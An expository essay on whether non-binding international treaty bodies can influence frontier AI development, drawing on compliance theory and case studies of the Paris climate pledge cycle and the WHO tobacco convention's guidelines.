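# Can treaty bodies without binding obligations steer frontier AI development?

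## What treaty bodies are and how they influence states without binding power

Treaty bodies are the standing institutions that states set up to oversee a treaty. They usually include a regular conference of all member states, a procedure for reviewing what each member has done, and one or more committees of specialists. Most can ask questions, give advice and publish findings, but few can order a government to do anything, and fewer still can order a company. States have created such bodies for climate change, tobacco, human rights, the ozone layer and many other subjects. Lawyers and political scientists have argued for more than thirty years about how much these bodies achieve.

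The same question now arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, mostly in the United States and China. The international bodies that deal with AI can convene, assess and recommend. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), for example, calls for one summary report a year from the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Even this limited role has met resistance. The Inquirer quoted an American representative as saying that the country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. If governments refuse to give these bodies binding power, any influence they have must come from something else.

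### Three senses of "binding"

A critic who calls a treaty body toothless may mean any of three things, which do not always occur together in practice. The treaty may create no legal duties. It may create only duties of procedure, such as reporting and attending meetings, and no duties to achieve a result, such as cutting or banning something. Or the treaty may be strict, but the decisions of its conference and committees may create no duties of their own.

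| Founding text | What it asks for | Body's outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Results | Binding | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer: members cut listed chemicals, and their meeting can tighten the cuts |
| Binding | Results | Non-binding | Biological Weapons Convention: a total ban, with review conferences that adopt shared understandings of the text |
| Binding | Procedure | Binding | Paris Agreement's rule on information: states explain their climate pledges in the form their conference lays down |
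| Binding | Procedure | Non-binding | Ramsar Convention on wetlands, as first written: states list sites and report changes, and the conference advises |
| Non-binding | Results | Non-binding | UN Sustainable Development Goals: targets for 2030 and a yearly forum on progress |
| Non-binding | Procedure | Non-binding | UN Global Dialogue on AI: governments meet and discuss the scientific panel's report |

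The two missing combinations, in which a non-binding text creates a body with binding powers, are unlikely to exist. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) says the most basic principle of international law is that states cannot be legally bound without their consent, and a non-binding text does not provide that consent.

Whether a treaty body can bind states depends largely on the treaty's wording. Fitzmaurice (2023), in *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty*, contrasts the Montreal Protocol, which expressly allows its members' meeting to impose obligations, with the tobacco convention, whose conference issues guidelines that remain soft law (norms without legal force). The same conference can also produce both binding and non-binding decisions. *Is soft law really soft*, published by BIICL, a London institute of comparative law, classes the decisions of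 the climate conferences as non-binding in principle. Yet the International Court of Justice, in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, found that such decisions do create duties wherever the treaty provides for it. "Non-binding body" therefore means a conference, review or committee whose outputs create no legal duty, even where the treaty behind it is binding, and the term applies to only some of the outputs of certain bodies.

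### The institutions and their working year

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims, principles and institutions and leaves most specific duties to later agreements. The UN climate convention of 1992 is the standard example. In an ordinary year, its text doesn't change, new states join, and existing members file required reports. A protocol is a later treaty, attached to the framework convention, that adds specific duties for the states that join it. The Kyoto Protocol set numerical limits on emissions for certain developed countries. The International Court of Justice noted that it had its own conditions for entry into force and that only members of the parent convention could join. During the year, a protocol's members measure their performance against its figures.

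The conference of the parties, or COP, is the regular meeting of all states that have joined a treaty, and it acts as the treaty's governing body. COPs usually meet every year or two. The conference reads the national reports, sets priorities and adopts decisions. Smaller bodies on finance, science or compliance prepare its work, and a bureau of elected members continues it between sessions. The Institute of International Law's *Status and Functions of the Conferences or Meetings of Parties* (2025) lists consensus, majority voting and opt-out procedures among the ways COPs decide. Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block an outcome.

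A review mechanism is a set procedure by which states or companies report what they have done and others examine the report. It follows a yearly cycle of filing, questions, replies and publication. The Institute of International Law says such procedures in environmental treaties are meant to encourage compliance in a "non-confrontational and transparent manner". When each state sets its own target and is then reviewed on it, the system is called pledge and review.

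An expert committee is a group of specialists that assesses evidence or conduct under a treaty or UN mandate and issues non-binding findings. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) use a narrower term, "expert treaty body", for experts who serve in their personal capacity under a treaty and outside any international organization. The UN's AI panel falls outside that definition because it was created by a resolution, but it works in much the same way. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by a civil-society project, describes forty members who deliver an annual report and give updates up to twice a year.

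### Routes of influence

Influence often begins with shared evidence. A committee summarizes the research, governments come to rely on the summary, and they dispute the facts less. This can take years. Chayes and Chayes point out that the first UN conference on the ozone layer met in 1977, eight years before the first ozone treaty, and that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change worked for two years before climate negotiations opened in 1991. Where this works, delegations that once brought rival figures begin to cite the same ones and argue instead about who should act and who should pay. People other than diplomats can also come to rely on the shared evidence. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the International Court of Justice stressed the climate panel's role in providing the best available science.

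A common standard can define what counts as doing enough, which evidence alone does not. The treaty on trade in endangered species relaxes its rules for animals "bred in captivity", a phrase that members interpreted in conflicting ways until their conference adopted a detailed definition. A European protocol on air pollution required a 30 percent cut in sulphur emissions by 1993 but left open whether emissions could rise again afterwards. The members' Executive Body recorded a "common understanding" that they could not. According to Fitzmaurice, that interpretation and a similar one on nitrogen oxides had a serious effect on findings that certain states had not complied. The sign of such influence is the same definition or threshold appearing in national statutes that previously differed. For AI, it might also appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies state which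 model capabilities would trigger which safeguards.

Reporting can change the government that has to write the report. To publish a national inventory of greenhouse gases, as the climate convention requires of every party, a state needs an office, a method and a way to get data from power companies. Chayes and Chayes describe a related effect in treaty negotiations: the American position on ozone had to clear the departments of commerce and energy, the environmental and space agencies, the budget office and several others before anyone could present it abroad. They also observe that many modern treaties formally bind states but aim mainly to regulate private conduct, so a government must build a domestic regime of laws, rules and inspections to comply. Frontier AI would be a case of this kind. If reporting had changed a government, one would expect to see new units, new budget lines and data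 that the government did not hold before, all dating from after the reporting duty began. A report that a foreign ministry puts together alone, from material already public, is a sign that reporting has not had this effect.

Once a treaty body publishes a report, people in the country concerned can use it for their own purposes. Dai (2002), in a study of information systems in treaty regimes, notes that informal enforcement can be domestic as well as international. Campaigners quote a committee's findings, opposition members read them out in parliament, and lawyers cite them in pleadings. Quotation alone is weak evidence of influence, since campaigners will quote anything that helps them. The evidence is stronger when a government or court changes its position and gives the finding as a reason.

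Reputation among peers can also influence states. Downs and Jones describe it as central to the dominant theory of how states cooperate without a central authority. A state that breaks its word should find others less willing to deal with it. The pressure can be personal. In an account that Chayes and Chayes cite, early meetings on the postwar trade agreement resembled a reunion of the people who had drafted it, and a breach of the rules would have embarrassed them individually. If reputation matters, laggards should improve shortly before their turn for review, and persistent offenders should have more trouble reaching deals in other negotiations. The second effect is difficult to document, because states have many reasons for refusing a deal.

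The last route is hardening, in which a non-binding norm passes into a protocol, a national law or a court's reasoning. The International Law Commission (2018) says that when a treaty's parties agree on what it means, their agreement need not be legally binding for interpreters to take it into account. In 2025 the International Court of Justice applied this idea to COP decisions and used them to read the 1.5°C limit as the Paris Agreement's primary temperature goal, although the agreement's own text speaks of pursuing efforts towards it. Expert committees have a weaker claim, since the Commission adds that a state's silence should not be presumed to mean it accepts a committee's reading. Hardening is the easiest route to trace, because a phrase appears first in a non-binding text and later in a binding one, and the drafters or judges cite where they found it.

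Giving consensus texts legal force may also have a drawback. In *From Sidelines to Center Stage* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastián Rioseco and Tejas Rao expect delegations to argue over every detail of wording now that a consensus text may acquire such force, and they wonder whether future decisions will carry disclaimers. States accept soft language partly because it doesn't bind them. If a body's advice regularly becomes law, its members could let it advise on less.

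### Management or enforcement

Whether these routes are enough depends on why states break their commitments. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes assume that states tend to comply. They concede that nobody can prove this statistically, since there is no clear way to weigh, for example, Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They defend it as the more useful assumption for anyone trying to improve compliance. They argue that governments save effort by following a settled rule instead of constantly recalculating their interests. Governments also helped to write the treaty, so it reflects their interests to some degree, and the negotiation may have changed how they see those interests. Finally, officials, like other people, feel some obligation to obey the law.

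On this view, states rarely violate treaties deliberately. Apparent violations usually come from ambiguous language, from governments that lack the money or skill to do what they promised, or from the time that large social and economic changes take. The remedy is management, which means clarifying the rules, helping states that are struggling, and making every state's conduct visible, all of which a non-binding body can do.

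One of Chayes and Chayes's own examples fits their theory poorly. The 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed certain radars only on the periphery of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and the United States did not react. The next one, at Krasnoyarsk, was about 700 kilometres from the border. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought the American silence had contributed to the choice of site. If so, the vague word "periphery" gave the Soviet Union a chance to test what the United States would tolerate, more than it caused the problem.

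Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but dispute what it shows. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that the under-rehearsed orchestras switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they avoid the ones they expect to break. The important measure is therefore a treaty's depth of cooperation, which is how far its terms move states from what they would otherwise have done.

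Their model shows why deeper agreements should need stronger enforcement. Two countries each levy tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut, but each can gain more, for a while, by cheating. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened retaliation has to grow too. With the values they chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut above about 37 percent. The argument rests on this relation between the size of the cut and the threat needed to sustain it. The exact figures depend on assumed payoffs and don't apply outside the model.

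Downs and colleagues first cite arms control. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based launchers at roughly existing levels, and the second would have let total warheads grow by 50 to 70 percent, so compliance required little change. In trade, commitments did deepen, but enforcement grew with them. The World Trade Organization, for example, took away the losing state's power to veto a ruling against it. The deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because those agreements had almost no enforcement provisions. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing and that the old baseline no longer meant much. That may well be right, but it is convenient, and a defender of management could ask what deep, unenforced treaty they would ever accept as evidence against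 their view.

Whether management is enough depends on how often states face a real temptation to cheat. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if such situations are less common in important fields than game theorists assume. For frontier AI, the answer probably varies by duty. A government that reports on how its companies test their models gives up little and gains little by lying. A government that holds its companies back while a rival's companies carry on is in the same position as the country that has cut its tariffs. Management might therefore be enough for reporting but not for restraint. Dai points out that information about compliance matters whether non-compliance is treated as a problem of management or of enforcement.

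### The selection effect, and two tests

The orchestra story illustrates a selection effect, in which a treaty gets credit for what its members would have done anyway. This error can be large. In a hypothetical example, ten states join a treaty under which 70 percent of the frontier models released in each country should first pass an outside safety test, and ten other states stay out. Five years later, the rate is 80 percent in every member state and 30 percent in every other state. All the members have met the target, but they were already at 55 percent when they signed and were gaining 4 points a year, so they would have reached 75 percent without the treaty. The treaty therefore accounts for only 5 points of the 50-point gap between members and non-members.

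How much a treaty appears to demand depends on the baseline. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the position at signature or the trend before it, and admit that both are crude. The imaginary treaty demanded a rise of 15 points from the position at signature, but nothing beyond the trend. If the members' testing began to rise only when negotiations opened, however, the negotiations may have caused part of that rise, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, and subtracting it would understate the treaty's effect. A treaty can also fail even when its members comply. Members of the whaling convention kept within their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

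A regime acts as a ratchet when each round of commitments is at least as strong as the last and states change their conduct accordingly. Successive commitments need to be compared in the same unit, because a new target with a new base year can look stronger than it is. Checking conduct requires measurements, preferably from someone other than the government concerned. A ratchet can pause for a round, but a regime is stagnating if its meetings and reports continue round after round without stronger commitments or changed conduct.

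Some regimes will fit neither description. If pledges rise but conduct doesn't improve, the second part of the ratchet has failed. If both improve because a cheap substitute came on the market or a powerful state threatened sanctions, there is a ratchet, but the non-binding body can't be credited with it unless there is evidence that one of the routes above operated at the right time and the change exceeds what the earlier trend would have produced. These changes take time to observe. A COP that meets every second year takes four years to hold three sessions, and conduct changes later still, so it may be too early to judge a young body.

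## Climate: the Paris Agreement's cycle of national pledges

The climate regime has a long enough record to evaluate. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, and its conference has met almost every year since 1995. They first tried binding targets with a penalty for missing them, then targets that each state sets for itself.

### From binding targets to national pledges

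The 1992 convention set developed countries the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the wording was so loose that the aim was hard to breach. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, nearly forty industrialized countries accepted numerical targets that together amounted to a cut of about 5 percent from 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, accepted none. A state that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess, plus 30 percent, in the next period.

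A state could easily escape the penalty by refusing a target for the next period or leaving the protocol. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in December 2011. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Months before the Kyoto conference, its Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited developed countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. Japan and Russia declined targets for the second period, and the remaining targets covered about a seventh of world emissions.

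All 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol formally met their first targets, nine of them with the help of credits bought from elsewhere. But Russian and Ukrainian emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry years before the protocol, so both countries could meet their targets without further cuts. This fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them.

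Governments failed to agree on a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol at Copenhagen in 2009, and a group of leaders drafted an accord that invited each country to list its own target. The idea got its present name at Warsaw in 2013, when the two chairs of the negotiations proposed a decision on "nationally determined contributions". In an account published by the environment institute IIED (2021), one of the chairs rejects the view that chairs may propose text only when the parties ask for it, and writes that the concept would not have become a reality if the two had accepted that rule.

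Negotiators gave up binding targets because the largest emitters would not accept them. China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter, so a treaty that bound only the old industrial countries would have missed most of the growth in emissions. China and India refused binding caps, and no American president could expect the 67 Senate votes needed to approve them. Letting each country set its own pledge avoided both problems. The need to avoid a Senate vote also affected the wording of the Paris text. On the last day, American lawyers noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" lead with economy-wide cuts. The secretariat read out a correction to "should", and the conference adopted the agreement soon afterwards.

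### The cycle, article by article

The carefully varied verbs in the Centre for International Law's *2015 Paris Agreement* (2015) largely determine which provisions are binding.

| Article | What it asks for | Key word | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2, 4.9 | Submit a national pledge every five years | shall | Yes |
| 4.2 | Pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting the pledge | shall | Yes, as a duty to make the effort |
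| 4.3 | Make each pledge stronger than the last | will | Lawyers disagreed until 2025 |
| 4.4 | Developed countries lead with economy-wide cuts | should | No |
| 13.7 | Report an emissions inventory and progress towards the pledge | shall | Yes |
| 14 | Take stock of collective progress every five years | shall | The conference must do it, but the result only informs the next pledges |
| 15 | Promote compliance through an expert committee | non-punitive | The committee cannot impose sanctions |

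In *The 2015 Paris Agreement*, the legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani (2016) describes the treaty as a mix of hard, soft and non-obligations with blurred boundaries between them. In *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, she calls the duties on emissions "binding obligations of conduct". A state must prepare a pledge and pursue measures to meet it. If it does both in earnest, missing its target does not by itself breach the treaty.

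Under the Paris Agreement, a government submits a pledge in 2025 for 2035. Every two years it files a transparency report on its emissions and progress. Outside experts check the report against common rules and list areas for improvement, and other governments then question the government in an open session. In 2028 the conference holds a global stocktake, which adds up all governments' efforts and compares the total with the temperature goal. The government then writes its next pledge, due in 2030, in light of that result.

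No one in this cycle has a mandate to tell a particular government that its pledge is too low. Expert reviewers may not judge whether a pledge is adequate. The compliance committee may open a case when a state fails to submit a pledge or a report, but may not examine the content of what the state submits. Only the stocktake assesses adequacy, and it does so for all countries combined. A state that is doing too little can therefore agree that the collective effort falls short without conceding anything about its own.

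### Whether the pledges have ratcheted

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly Emissions Gap Report that projects warming by 2100 if states keep their pledges and under their existing policies. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) compares its results with the previous year's, and the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) gives the newest results. Climate Action Tracker, a group of independent analysts, makes similar estimates in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

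| Estimate | If states meet their pledges | Under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2015 | 3 to 3.5°C | just under 4°C |
| UNEP, 2024 | 2.6 to 2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.3 to 2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.7°C |

The outlook under current policies has improved by about a degree since Paris. This large change meets the first requirement for a ratchet, but most of it is not recent. Climate Action Tracker finds that collective action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years", with advances in some countries cancelling retreats in others. In *New climate pledges barely lower global warming projections* (2025), UNEP attributes 0.1°C of that year's apparent improvement to changes of method and expects the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. The withdrawal can explain some of the rise in the pledge figure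 a year later.

Most governments missed the 10 February 2025 deadline for the latest round of pledges. In *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* (2025), the climate news site Carbon Brief counted 13 of 195 parties on time, while IISD's *15 of 195 Parties to Paris Agreement Meet Deadline* (2025) counted 15. By a second deadline at the end of September, 60 parties had submitted or announced targets, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. By 27 March 2026 the number had passed 130. The binding duty to submit therefore worked on most states, but a year late, and no state faced consequences for the delay.

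The International Energy Agency finds in *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) that the new pledges, most of them for 2035, would not cut emissions faster than the old ones for 2030. UNEP's figures, reported in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), also show no acceleration. Full delivery of the pledges would put emissions 5 to 8 percent below 2025 levels by 2030 and 11 to 15 percent below by 2035, which is a little over one percentage point a year in both halves of the decade. Each state can claim progression because its new pledge sets a lower number for a later year, even though the collective effort per year has not increased. Of the routes back to 1.5°C that UNEP still considers possible, the one with the lowest peak in warming needs a cut of 45 percent by 2035.

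Countries have changed their conduct less than their promises. World emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016, reaching 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog's reprint of UNEP's summary, adds that 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes over the past decade, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Of the two tests of a ratchet, the Paris cycle passed the first for about six years and has since nearly stagnated. At most, it has slowed the growth of emissions, and even that may owe little to the treaty.

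### The treaty or cheap solar panels

Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports UNEP's view that the Paris Agreement played a key role in lowering warming projections and in spurring renewable energy, policies and targets. Nobody can reliably estimate that effect in degrees, because there is no way to observe a world in which the Paris talks failed.

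The main rival explanation is the falling price of clean technology. Solar modules became about 90 percent cheaper over the 2010s, and battery packs followed a similar path. Solar prices began falling well before 2015, as German subsidies created a mass market from 2000 onwards and Chinese factories with state support then drove down costs. Those subsidies may have owed something to the Kyoto targets, but they predate Paris. Domestic politics also mattered. The United States passed its largest climate law in 2022 and repealed much of it in 2025, and changes in party control of Washington explain both events better than the agreement's reviews do.

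Part of the fall in projected warming is a correction of 2015 forecasts that were too pessimistic. UNEP's 2026 summary notes that solar and wind have continuously outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since Paris, and that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than analysts predicted ten years ago. If forecasters had predicted solar prices better, the starting figure would have been lower and the treaty would appear to have achieved less.

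The selection effect also appears within the treaty. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026), summarizing UNEP's latest findings, observes that the countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than what they would achieve on current trends. Counting met pledges would therefore reward countries for setting weak targets.

The treaty's influence is easiest to see in what governments promise. Few countries had a net-zero target before 2015, but most large economies had one by the end of 2021. Many announced theirs in the run-up to the Glasgow conference, where governments expected to present new pledges. Climate Action Tracker projects 1.9°C of warming if governments keep every such promise, and 2.7°C under present policies. The difference roughly reflects how far governments' actions fall short of the promises the cycle has drawn from them.

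### A laboratory test of pledge and review

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) made the missing comparison on a small scale in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*. They put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in 39 groups of five. Each student held five black chips worth 10 cents each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, which stood for cheap and expensive ways of cutting emissions, though the instructions never mentioned the climate. Every chip paid into a common pot earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the pot held 50 chips or fewer, each player lost €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell by two percentage points with every chip and reached zero at 100.

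Contributing a red chip cost a player €1. Once the pot had passed 50, each red chip returned 45 cents to every player, 5 cents directly and 40 cents through lower expected losses. The group as a whole gained €2.25, but the contributor lost 55 cents net. A group had only 25 black chips, so it could not pass 50 without red ones.

The players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then announced a non-binding pledge, and finally they contributed their chips over two rounds. Everyone's figures were shown after each step. Some groups played without any review. In the others, players graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), either after the pledges, between the two contribution rounds, or at the end. The grades did not affect players' earnings.

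In all four versions, the average target was higher than the average pledge, which was higher than the average contribution. Across all groups, players pledged about 85 of the 100 chips. The median group contributed about 60 in three versions and more than 70 in the version with review at the end. Average contributions were 19 percent higher with review at the end than with no review, and the average risk of catastrophe was 62 percent instead of 84 percent, but the difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = .112). The evidence that review affected proposals was stronger. Players proposed targets about 13 chips higher when they knew that grades would follow the pledges or the final contributions.

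Free riders caused much of the shortfall. The six groups that failed outright pledged an average of 74.5 chips but contributed 50 or fewer. On average, these groups had between one and two members who gave almost nothing in the first round, and others cut back once they saw this. The eleven most successful groups had one such player in total.

Students playing once for a few euros are a poor stand-in for governments that will meet again for decades. The game also left out voters, courts and campaigners, who might punish a government for a bad grade, and it kept the price of a chip fixed, although the price of solar power has changed. In other ways the game was easier than real negotiations, because players had perfect information and made their pledges in a single unit. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that pledge and review does no harm but needs other measures too, such as an amendment to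 the ozone treaty on the gases used in refrigeration, which governments adopted later that year. As in the experiment, the temperature goal has so far been more ambitious than the pledges, and the pledges more ambitious than the policies.

### Belém and Antalya

Governments might close that gap together at the yearly conference. At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than 80 countries asked for a roadmap away from fossil fuels. Oil producers and others objected, and the main decision did not mention fossil fuels. Governments did agree to call for tripling adaptation funding by 2035 and to set up a mechanism to help workers through the transition. The Brazilian presidency then offered to write the roadmap on its own authority, outside the formal talks.

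COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, did worse. It was the longest climate conference in history and ended on 22 November 2026 without its main political text, the "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the pact in the final hours because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up finance. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for an advocacy network that often speaks for developing countries, instead blame the EU for threatening to walk out. They say that many developing countries would have adopted the pact despite its faults.

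In both accounts, the side that wanted a stronger text used the veto. Critics of the consensus rule usually focus on laggards, but the rule also lets ambitious states refuse a weak text, which makes sense if they expect the text to serve as a benchmark later. As a result, governments in Antalya carried over to the next session two items at the core of the pledge cycle, the work programme on cutting emissions and the guidance on what pledges should contain. They also postponed an item on how the conference takes decisions.

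The presidency counted 36 agenda items on which countries did agree, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Carbon Brief calls the results on just transition and disaster support fairly limited or procedural. More happened outside the formal talks, where around 80 nations signed up to a goal of meeting 35 percent of final energy use with electricity by 2035. Such coalitions don't need consensus, and no one reviews whether their members do what they pledged.

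### How the science enters

Several hundred scientists assess the published literature for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does no research of its own. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Governments then meet for a week or more to approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The authors attend and can refuse any wording that the chapters don't support, so governments can soften or delete a finding but can't easily insert a false one. In 2014, governments cut a summary's figures that sorted emissions by countries' income groups, though the full chapters kept the analysis. They did so because several delegations feared that the grouping would later be used as a basis for obligations.

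In exchange for such deletions, governments can no longer disown the text that remains. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, which the Paris conference had requested, is an example. It found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. At that year's climate conference, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked the conference from "welcoming" the report. Three years later, in Glasgow, the conference included the 45 percent figure in its own decision. By then, the report had already influenced British law. Ministers had asked their statutory advisers to reconsider the country's 2050 target in light of it, and in June 2019 Parliament raised the target from an 80 percent cut in emissions to net zero.

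However, the procedure is slow. The IPCC's last full assessment took about eight years, and through 2025 governments repeatedly failed to agree on whether the next one should be ready for the 2028 stocktake. An eight-year cycle would be too slow for frontier AI, where a finding can go out of date in months, and the UN's AI panel reports every year.

### Hardening through the courts

Courts have judged whether particular governments' targets were high enough, which the expert reviewers may not do. The first major success was the Urgenda case in the Netherlands. In 2007 the IPCC published a range of emissions cuts for developed countries, 25 to 40 percent below 1990 levels by 2020. Climate conferences then cited the range in their decisions, none of which bound the Dutch government to it. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to reach at least 25 percent. The legal duty came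 from the European Convention on Human Rights, and the judges used the conference decisions as evidence of what states themselves accepted as necessary. Dutch emissions in 2020 were just over 25 percent below the 1990 level. The government had restricted coal power to meet the target, though the pandemic and a mild winter also helped.

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that the national climate law left too much of the burden to the years after 2030. Within months, parliament raised the emissions cut required by 2030 from 55 to 65 percent and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. These stronger targets can be traced to the ruling, whereas few such increases can be traced to the pledge cycle alone. The ruling again drew its legal force from a domestic text, the constitution, and used the Paris temperature goal as its standard.

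Other cases have gone the opposite way. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that ministers could approve plans for a third runway at Heathrow without treating the Paris Agreement as government policy. Shell's case is closer to that of an AI company. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the firm to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030, a figure drawn from the global pathways. The appeal court agreed in 2024 that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but annulled the order because it found no scientific consensus on the percentage required of a single company. Judges who wanted to hold an AI developer to an international standard would face this difficulty at an earlier step, because AI has no agreed global quantity from which to derive a company's share.

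The International Court of Justice went furthest in its July 2025 advisory opinion, where it rejected the view that states may put whatever they like in their pledges. The Court found that each state must act with stringent due diligence, and that the parties must submit successive pledges, each more ambitious than the last, that together are capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. It thus read the "will" of Article 4.3, which many lawyers had taken as an expectation, as a duty. The Court added that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies.

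The Court's advisory opinion isn't binding, and it has had little visible effect on the pledges so far. More than half of the current round arrived after the opinion was issued in July 2025, yet the IEA found no increase in the pace of cuts. Many governments had already drafted their pledges by then, so the round due in 2030 will be a fairer test. National judges may act on the opinion sooner.

### The American withdrawals

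Article 28 of the Paris Agreement lets a state give notice of withdrawal once it has been a party for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. The first American withdrawal took effect in November 2020 and lasted 107 days, until President Biden brought the country back. President Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention and from the IPCC. Leaving the convention may be harder to reverse, because only its members can join the Paris Agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would need a new Senate vote.

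The American withdrawal has a modest direct effect on projected warming, which Climate Action Tracker puts at 0.06 to 0.07°C and UNEP at 0.1°C. Its effect on the pledges is larger. The Albanian site AEA reports from UNEP's 2025 assessment that fully delivering the pledges would cut emissions by 12 to 15 percent from 2019 levels by 2035 with the American pledge, and by 9 to 11 percent without it. Jennifer Morgan, Germany's former climate envoy, argues in e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* that institutional support for the agreement continues "despite two pull-outs by the U.S." However, membership is an imperfect guide to conduct. Climate Action Tracker names Canada and New Zealand, which are both still parties, alongside the United States as countries rolling back their climate policies.

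The agreement can survive without the United States partly because the country emits only about a tenth of the world's greenhouse gases. American companies do a far larger share of frontier AI development, so if the United States left an AI treaty, the treaty would no longer cover much of the activity it was meant to steer.

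## Tobacco: the WHO convention and its non-binding guidelines

The tobacco treaty covers most of the world but not the United States, which signed it in 2004 and never ratified it. It targets companies more directly than the climate agreements do. A few multinational firms and state monopolies make most of the world's cigarettes, and a government can meet its obligations only by regulating what those firms print, advertise and sell.

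Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) began negotiating the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 1999 and adopted it in May 2003. It took effect in February 2005 and had 181 parties by July 2020. *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* (Hiilamo and Glantz, 2021) ranks it among the UN treaties that states have joined fastest.

### From general articles to detailed guidelines

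The WHO tobacco convention is a framework convention, but it contains some firm duties with deadlines alongside much vaguer ones. Under Article 7, the conference of the parties, which meets roughly every two years, must propose guidelines for carrying out several of the articles. Groups of government officials drafted these guidelines, which create no legal duties, and the conference adopted them by consensus. IARC, the WHO's cancer research agency, records that the second conference unanimously approved the guidelines on smoke-free places in July 2007. Those on packaging, advertising and industry interference followed in November 2008, and those on taxation in 2014.

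| Subject | What the convention requires | What the guidelines add |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke (Article 8) | Protection from smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places | Complete bans within five years, without smoking rooms or ventilation as substitutes |
| Packaging (Article 11) | Warnings that "should" cover half of the main display areas and "shall" cover at least 30 percent, within three years | Pictures, warnings as large as possible, and a suggestion to consider plain packaging |
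| Advertising (Article 13) | A comprehensive ban within five years, as far as the national constitution allows | A ban that includes shop displays and treats the pack itself as advertising |
| Tax (Article 6) | Tax and price policies that serve health aims, "where appropriate" for prices | Taxes that make tobacco less affordable over time, with no target rate |
| Industry influence (Article 5.3) | Protection of health policy from the industry's interests, in accordance with national law | Few and public meetings, no partnerships, no industry staff on delegations |

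A government that allowed ventilated smoking rooms in every bar could have argued that it was complying with Article 8, but after 2007 it could no longer claim to be following the conference's interpretation of it.

The guidelines on industry influence go furthest beyond the convention's text. Their premise is that the tobacco industry's interests cannot be reconciled with those of public health. Under the guidelines, officials should therefore meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, disclose those meetings, and refuse voluntary codes that companies offer in place of laws. AI governance has no equivalent rule, and AI companies take part in many of its forums.

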